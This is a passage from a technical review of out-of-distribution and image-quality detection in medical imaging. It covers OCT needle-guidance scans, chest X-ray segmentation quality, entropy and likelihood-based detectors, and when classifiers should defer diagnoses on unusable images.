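For the OOD detector they needed only 334 clean scans, which they picked by hand because the retina was identifiable. The detector, MahaAD, uses an image network trained on ImageNet photographs, with no further training on OCT. The network has nine blocks of layers. For each block k, MahaAD averages the features over the positions in the scan to get a vector f(k), and fits a single Gaussian with mean μ(k) and covariance S(k) to the vectors from the 334 clean scans. A new scan gets the score

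s = Σ √( (f(k) − μ(k))ᵀ S(k)⁻¹ (f(k) − μ(k)) ), with the sum running over the nine blocks

This is the Mahalanobis distance at several depths, without classes or learned weights. A scan whose score passes the threshold is not sent to the distance network.

Jungo and colleagues compared it with five other detectors:

- A supervised classifier, which learned to separate clean scans from scans that the team had damaged with noise, smoothing, shifts in depth or changes in brightness.
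- Glow, a generative model that estimates how probable a scan is.
- The entropy of the distance network's own output.
- A Mahalanobis distance computed on the raw brightness values instead of network features.
- The signal-to-noise ratio, here the mean brightness of the scan divided by its standard deviation.

In the first experiment, the researchers damaged a growing share of 2,000 test scans, from none to 90%. They used the four faults the supervised classifier was trained on and four others: changed contrast, stripes, bright rectangles and zooming. Each detector then removed its highest-scoring scans, as many as had been damaged, and the researchers measured the average distance error on the rest.

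With MahaAD, the error stayed almost constant no matter how many scans were damaged. The supervised classifier did equally well, but it had trained on half of the fault types. MahaAD was better at detecting the four types that were new to the classifier, especially zooming and rectangles.

The remaining four detectors did worse than no detector. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 scans are damaged. Without rejection, 20% of the scans that reach the distance network are damaged. Removing 400 scans at random keeps that share at about 20%, and removing 400 clean scans raises it to 25%. So a detector can increase the average error only if it tends to discard clean scans, or if it keeps the damaged scans that cause the largest errors. For entropy and the signal-to-noise ratio, the increase in error was already noticeable with 20% of the scans damaged.

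Entropy failed here even though it had caught about 85% of the unusable photographs in Wang and colleagues' fundus experiment, so results on one task may not hold on another. A fundus classifier spreads its probability over diseases, while the distance network spreads it over positions along a line. A bright stripe or rectangle might make the distance network put most of its probability on one wrong position, which would give low entropy, but the study did not test this.

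The experiment made the task easier for every detector by having each remove exactly as many scans as the team had damaged. That number would not be available to a surgical robot, which would have to rely on a fixed threshold.

The second experiment used 258 scans with real faults and 258 clean ones. The faults hid the surface of the retina, so the team had no true distance to compare with and could measure only detection. MahaAD was again the best, and the supervised classifier did much worse than on artificial faults. The signal-to-noise ratio improved, which the researchers attributed to selecting the scans by eye, since people probably pick bad scans that differ in simple properties such as brightness. MahaAD's mistakes were mostly on borderline scans. It accepted some bad ones with retina-like structures and rejected some good ones in which a deep layer of the retina was unusually bright.

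This is some of the best evidence that a detector built on photographs can recognise unusable medical images. The network that supplied the features had never trained on an OCT scan, and the same formula failed when applied to raw brightness values. Stripes, blur and noise change the basic texture of an image, which a network trained on photographs is well suited to detecting, whereas a disease may change only a small detail. This difference may explain why the diffusion model that Abdi and colleagues trained on ImageNet was close to useless for detecting disease.

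The test was small, and the eyes of dead pigs don't bleed or move as a patient's eye can. Rejecting a scan also leaves the robot without a distance reading. The researchers suggest filling these gaps with earlier readings, which could work for a few lost scans but not for a long run of them.

### A mobile phone among the chest X-rays

Public research collections also contain unusable images. In *CheXmask*, Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues (2024) used a network to outline the lungs and heart on 657,566 chest X-rays from five collections. There were too many outlines to check by hand, so they estimated the quality of each with a method called reverse classification accuracy.

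The method first assumes that the outline on a new X-ray is correct. It then deforms the X-ray to match each of five similar reference X-rays whose true outlines are known, and applies the same deformation to the outline. If the deformed outlines fit the true ones well, the original was probably good. The method averages the five Dice scores to estimate the original outline's real Dice score. On test images with known outlines, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the real score.

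The X-rays with the lowest estimates included very noisy images, side views labelled as frontal ones, and an X-ray of a mobile phone. The researchers recommend using only outlines with an estimate above 0.7. In three of the five collections, at least 1% of the X-rays fall below this value, which adds up to more than 4,500 images.

Not all of these images are unusable. Children's X-rays and images that include both arms also tend to get low estimates, because the network was not trained on such images. The team did not count how many bad images score above 0.7, so the method's detection rate is unknown. Its advantage is that it tests the model's answer for each image, while most OOD scores measure only how unusual the image is.

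Stray images like these affect tests of detectors. Cao and colleagues took their familiar chest X-rays from the NIH set, one of the three collections, and treated side views as outliers. If a side view is hidden among the familiar images, correctly flagging it counts as a false alarm. This has little effect on AUROC but matters more at a strict threshold. A detector set to accept 95% of familiar images flags the other 5%, so if 1% of the set is unusable, up to a fifth of the flags counted as false alarms are correct.

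## Why low-quality images are a separate kind of failure

Researchers disagree about what kind of outlier an unusable image is. Cao and colleagues give wrongly prepared images their own category, between unrelated images and unseen diseases. This category covers blur and poor contrast, but also wrong file formats and changes in the acquisition protocol. Wang and colleagues describe their 1,066 unusable fundus photographs under the heading "non-target categories", alongside two sets of unseen diseases.

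*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) groups poor-quality images with non-dermatology images as examples of far-OOD detection, which it calls comparatively easy. This claim appears in a review of other people's work, and the paper's own benchmark does not test it because the outliers there are rare skin conditions. The claim does not hold for the UIOS model, which missed about one unusable photograph in ten but almost no OCT scans.

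Hong and colleagues count image quality as covariate shift, along with new viewing angles, new hospital protocols and new groups of patients. Gutbrod and colleagues also count surgical smoke as covariate shift, and they left lower-quality scans out of their stroke collection to avoid an unintended covariate shift. They make an exception for CT scans of familiar brains, which they count as near-OOD, and heavy smoke that hides the instrument seems to deserve the same exception.

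How developers categorize low-quality images affects what they do next. Hong and colleagues recommend that training sets include varied covariates, and suggest that further training on flagged images of this kind can improve the model. That makes sense for a slightly blurred X-ray, but if an image no longer shows the disease, training on it with the correct label teaches the network to give a diagnosis without evidence in the image.

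### The label stays the same but the evidence is lost

A blurred photograph of a diabetic eye still shows a diabetic eye, so it fits the formal definition of covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. But the definition doesn't require P(Y|X) to favour any one diagnosis. Nearly all the probability may belong to one disease when the photograph is clear, while the best possible prediction from a completely black photograph is the frequency of each disease among the clinic's patients.

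Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease. In sharp photographs, a doctor can see its main sign in 90% of diseased eyes, and something similar in 5% of healthy ones. If the doctor sees no sign, the chance of disease is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.2%

Now suppose blur hides the sign in all but 10% of diseased eyes. If the doctor again sees nothing, the chance of disease is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 9.5%

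This is almost the 10% the doctor would have assumed without a photograph. If half the signs were still visible, the result would be 5.5%. Evidence can therefore disappear gradually, with no natural point at which an image becomes unusable.

Some poor images have lost no evidence at all. Information theory expresses this with mutual information, I, which measures how much an image X reveals about a diagnosis Y. For any processing g,

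I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

The two sides are equal if the processing is reversible. Han and De Wilde's contrast reduction was nearly reversible, because stretching the brightness range restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Severe blur and overexposure, however, destroy detail.

How much a loss of detail matters depends on the task and the model's resolution. Blur that hides the tiny bulges of early diabetic retinopathy may leave the optic cup visible enough to check for glaucoma. Wang and colleagues shrank every photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, which removes some fine detail even from a sharp one. For some tasks, the fault in the image is evidence of the disease. Hong and colleagues list cataract among the diseases that fundus photographs can help to diagnose, and for a classifier with a cataract class, a hazy photograph could be a good example of that class.

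Unseen diseases are a different problem because a specialist may see the evidence clearly, but the model has no suitable class for it. Hong and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Collecting more training images can reduce epistemic uncertainty about a rare disease, but it cannot recover the detail missing from a new blurred photograph.

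### Weak features and the default output

A network's confidence can fall on a degraded image for a fairly simple reason. If the features h in the logit formula, z(c) = w(c) · h + b(c), shrink towards zero, only the constants b(c) remain, and the softmax gives the same default probabilities whatever the image shows. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this default is often close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, that answer is the share of each class in the training data:

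p(c) → N(c) / N

N(c) is the number of training images of class c, and N is the total. The UIOS training set, for example, has nine classes. Of its 6,016 photographs, 1,275 (21.2%) show normal eyes and 996 (16.6%) show diabetic retinopathy. Each of the other seven conditions makes up between 4.3% and 14.4% of the set.

Suppose an ordinary softmax network has learned these shares as its default. In a sharp photograph of diabetic retinopathy, the features add 8 to the logit for that disease and nothing to the other eight logits. The table shows what happens as the features weaken.

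| Strength of features | Probability of diabetic retinopathy | Probability of normal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8% | 0.04% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 91.5% | 2.1% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 59.4% | 10.3% | 1.47 |
| 0% | 16.6% | 21.2% | 2.08 |

The maximum entropy for nine classes is log 9, or about 2.20, so an entropy detector should easily flag a photograph with no usable features. Without a detector, the network would classify the diseased eye as "normal" once the features fell below about 3% of their original strength.

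The default is also a reasonable estimate when the photograph contains no diagnostic information and the patient comes from the same population as those in the training images. It matches the doctor's 10% in the earlier calculation. But no combination of the nine probabilities is right for an unseen disease.

Entropy would work much less well if most of the training photographs showed healthy eyes. If 90% of the eyes were normal and the other 10% were spread evenly over eight diseases, the default output would give "normal" a probability of 90% and have an entropy of only 0.53. That is close to the 0.45 in the second row of the table, where the network still gives the correct diagnosis with high confidence. A detector that accepts such photographs could also accept a ruined photograph as a healthy eye. This is a realistic concern because screening programmes see mostly healthy people.

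Kang and colleagues tested the idea on everyday photographs, drawings, skin images and text. They measured how far each test set had moved from the training data by training a small separate model to tell the two apart. The more easily the two could be told apart, the closer the original network's outputs tended to be to the default. In networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, rotating the images or adding noise also weakened the signal in later layers and moved the features out of the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. When they replaced the signal in a late layer with zero, the remaining constants produced nearly the default output.

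The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict when the pattern will hold. Their proof covers only simplified networks, and it does not contradict the overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues, which does not directly apply to images.

### Blurred photographs and OCT scans

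This mechanism could explain why entropy flagged most unusable fundus photographs in the study by Wang and colleagues. Blur and haze remove the edges of vessels and lesions, which may weaken the features and move the output towards the class shares. An OCT scan, by contrast, has sharp layers that could still produce strong features, and these might happen to favour one of the nine conditions. Wang and colleagues did not measure feature strength, so this explanation is a guess.

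The OCT result is also a problem for the broader claim. OCT scans differ more from fundus photographs than blurred fundus photographs do, so from the trend that Kang and colleagues found, we would expect higher entropy on the OCT scans. But entropy flagged very few of them, so weak features can explain at most half of the result.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure on everyday images. Networks trained on ImageNet were about as certain on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs, and detectors based on class outputs did no better than chance. An OCT scan also consists largely of parallel bands. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but the texture result shows that a network can be confident about an image with a clear pattern even when the image belongs to none of its classes.

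Researchers could easily test this explanation with the existing network by comparing the length of the feature vector h for sharp photographs, unusable photographs and OCT scans. They could also check whether the probabilities for unusable photographs approach each class's share of the training data. That pattern raises entropy, but so does dividing the probability between two or three plausible diseases, which would probably mean the network is still responding to ambiguous visible signs.

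### When smooth images look too familiar

A generative model gives an image a probability density, or likelihood, by learning what the training images look like. Using a low likelihood as a sign of an outlier seems natural, but it can fail badly on blurred images. To see why, consider a model that predicts each pixel from those before it. The logarithm of the likelihood is then a sum over pixels:

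log p(x) = Σ log p(x(i) | all earlier pixels)

Suppose the prediction errors e(i) on sharp training images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each pixel then contributes

−½ log(2πσ²) − e(i)² / (2σ²)

The second part averages −½ per pixel on a sharp image but is close to 0 on a very smooth one, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal and the errors are tiny. A grey image of 256 × 256 pixels could therefore gain almost 32,768 in log-likelihood, while the usual variation between sharp images is only about 181 if the errors are independent. The model would thus give the smooth image a far higher likelihood than any image it was trained on, and a detector that rejects only low values would accept it.

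Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues proposed a correction in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). They compare the likelihood with the size of the image after ordinary compression:

s = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the compressed size of the image in bits, and the first term is the number of bits the generative model would need to encode it. Suppose a sharp image takes 200,000 bits with the model and 260,000 with the compressor, while a smooth one takes 150,000 and 120,000. The smooth image looks more familiar by likelihood alone, because the model encodes it in fewer bits. Subtracting L(x) gives −60,000 for the sharp image and 30,000 for the smooth one, so the smooth image now looks less familiar.

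The correction works in this example because blur helps the compressor more than it helps the model. That may not happen with a blurred photograph of a retina, which still has the round outline and general colouring that a model trained on retinas can predict better than a general compressor can. A correction that catches simple images from another collection could therefore miss poor photographs of the kind the model was trained on.

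Li and colleagues have a more basic objection to likelihood, whether the image is blurred or not. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A generative model of familiar images estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two Gaussians that have a standard deviation of 1, one centred at 0 for familiar data and one centred at 2 for outliers. A perfect model of the familiar data detects the outliers with an AUROC of about 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data badly but raises the AUROC to about 92.1%, because the model then scores larger values as more foreign.

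Among models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. A modern diffusion model also failed badly in the same tests. The likelihood problem may also have contributed to the generative model Glow's poor result in Jungo and colleagues' needle-guidance experiment, where smoothing was one of eight kinds of image damage.

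One possible remedy is to flag images with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This would catch the smooth image in the pixel example. Abdi and colleagues use a two-sided rule of this kind with their diffusion score. Li and colleagues caution that a typical image can reasonably be defined in several ways, and that the choice can greatly change which outliers a detector finds.

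### A retake, a specialist or a referral for cataract

Wang and colleagues recommend that an experienced grader or ophthalmologist manually check every flagged image. This is safe if enough experts are available, but it is not always the most useful response. A poor photograph often needs to be retaken while the patient is still in the room. If the photograph is sharp but shows a disease the model was not trained on, a specialist needs to review it, because a retake would only show the same disease.

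Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are unusable, 50 show unseen diseases and 900 resemble the main UIOS test set. At the published rates, UIOS would flag about 45 unusable photographs, 43 unseen diseases and 88 photographs of familiar conditions. If the clinic sent all 176 to a specialist, about a quarter would be unreadable. Retaking all 176 instead would waste time on most of those patients and still leave the unseen diseases undiagnosed.

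Poor image quality can also be a sign of disease. The unusable photographs in the UIOS study had severe opacity, mishandling or overexposure. The operator usually causes mishandling and overexposure, and retaking the photograph may fix them. Opacity can come from the eye itself, for example from a cataract, so a clinic that discards the photograph without following up may miss a patient who needs surgery. Wang and colleagues report a single detection rate for all three faults, so their result doesn't show whether UIOS detects some of them more easily than others.

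Hong and colleagues attribute quality problems to incorrect operation or poor equipment, and leave out causes related to the patient. In the German study by Poschkamp and colleagues, patients with moderate or severe retinopathy were more likely than others to get no result from IDx-DR, so a missing result was weak evidence of disease. A network that falls back on the class proportions in its training data would not use this evidence and could underestimate the risk for these patients.

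Retaking a cloudy photograph can help to find the cause. If the second photograph is clear, the first was probably badly taken. If a careful second attempt is just as cloudy, the patient may need an eye examination even though nobody has seen the retina. The clinic should keep a record of both attempts, because an automatic system that stores only accepted photographs would have no record of a patient whose photographs were all rejected.

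An ensemble might, in principle, help to choose between a retake and a specialist. Its total uncertainty has two parts:

entropy of the average output = average entropy of the outputs + disagreement

Suppose two networks each give two diseases a probability of 50%. The total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their average prediction, is 0.69 nats, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one network instead gives the first disease 99% and the other gives it 1%, the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it comes from disagreement. The first pattern would fit an image that lacks evidence, and the second an image that the networks have never learned to interpret.

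In practice, the separation is unlikely to be that complete. Networks trained on the same photographs may share a default output, and could then also agree on a foreign image that produces weak features. Li and colleagues add that disagreement should shrink as the networks receive more familiar training data, even though unfamiliar images remain just as common. In one of their experiments, more training data made a method based on this kind of uncertainty worse at detecting outliers, until it was little better than an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues published only the overall detection rates for their ensemble, so their results don't show how the two parts behaved on unusable photographs.

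### Whether one failure detector is enough

Someone could object that all these categories are unnecessary. A patient is harmed by a wrong diagnosis, whatever caused it, so a detector should simply estimate the chance that the model is wrong:

r(x) = 1 − P(the model's answer is correct | x)

A hospital could then withhold a diagnosis whenever r(x) times the loss from an error exceeds the loss from a review. For an unseen disease or an OCT scan given to a fundus classifier, r is 1. For a blurred photograph that the model can still classify, r is low and no review is needed.

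This view avoids needless flags, such as those the histogram detector of Vasiliuk and colleagues raised on usable scans from new MRI scanners. It also shows why hospitals should not choose a method by its outlier AUROC alone. The better outlier detector can be worse at finding wrong diagnoses, as Anthony and Kamnitsas found with Mahalanobis distance.

Li and colleagues also warn against treating every shift as something to detect. They would often prefer a model that still works on noisy images or images from a new hospital to one that only flags them. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a set of outliers lowered its accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. If the same happened in a clinic, a model trained to be uncertain on poor photographs might do worse on slightly blurred ones it could otherwise have diagnosed.

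They mainly criticize confidence-based scores for measuring uncertainty about which known label is correct, when an OOD detector should determine whether the image comes from a different distribution. For example, ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects have high uncertainty even though they are in-distribution. Scores based on class outputs separated these photographs from real outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

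With an unusable photograph, however, the problem is uncertainty about the label. The disease may well be one of the model's classes, but the image doesn't show which one. Entropy can therefore be a sensible check for missing evidence even if it is a poor OOD detector, provided that the network's probabilities reflect how much evidence the image contains.

A pure failure detector falls short when a model is right by luck. Suppose 90% of patients are healthy and the model answers "normal" for every ruined photograph. If ruined photographs are equally common among healthy and diseased patients, the model is right 90% of the time, so r is only 0.1, yet it misses every diseased patient. A detector evaluated only on finding wrong answers would get credit for accepting most of these photographs. Weighting missed disease much more heavily than false alarms would solve this.

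Kang and colleagues tested a way to build penalties for wrong answers into training. Their network learned to predict rewards, which were +1 for choosing the correct class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, guessing without looking at the image gives an average reward of −3.5, so declining is the better default. As the researchers added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the network declined more often, while a standard classifier given the same choice almost never did.

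With the UIOS class shares, always answering "normal" would score −2.94, so declining would again be the default. But if 90% of the training photographs were normal, the same answer would score +0.5, and declining would be the default only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 9. A medical developer would need to set the penalty according to the mix of patients as well as the harm of a mistake.

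A clinic can use an estimate of r to decide whether to show a diagnosis. But even if the estimate is perfect, a score of 1 could come from an unseen disease, an OCT scan or the wrong file, so the clinic still needs to find the cause before it knows what to do next.

Detecting poor quality separately is also more promising than Li and colleagues' argument might suggest, because blur, noise and stripes can leave traces in a network's earlier layers that later layers discard. The detector that did best in the needle-guidance study used features from several depths. Li and colleagues examined features from the end of the network, and found that even a linear classifier trained on both familiar images and outliers could not fully separate some outlier sets. They concluded that no feature-based method could catch the remaining outliers, but their result applies only to the features they examined.

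Li and colleagues are similarly sceptical about adding an extra class for outliers. A network trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as example outliers, recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice. They argue that an extra class works only if its training examples share a common structure and represent the outliers the model will be given later. Unseen diseases rarely meet these conditions. Overexposure and blur come closer, because the same faults recur across clinics and developers can collect examples. Artificial examples are a weaker substitute, since Jungo and colleagues' supervised classifier did much worse on real faults than on the artificial ones.
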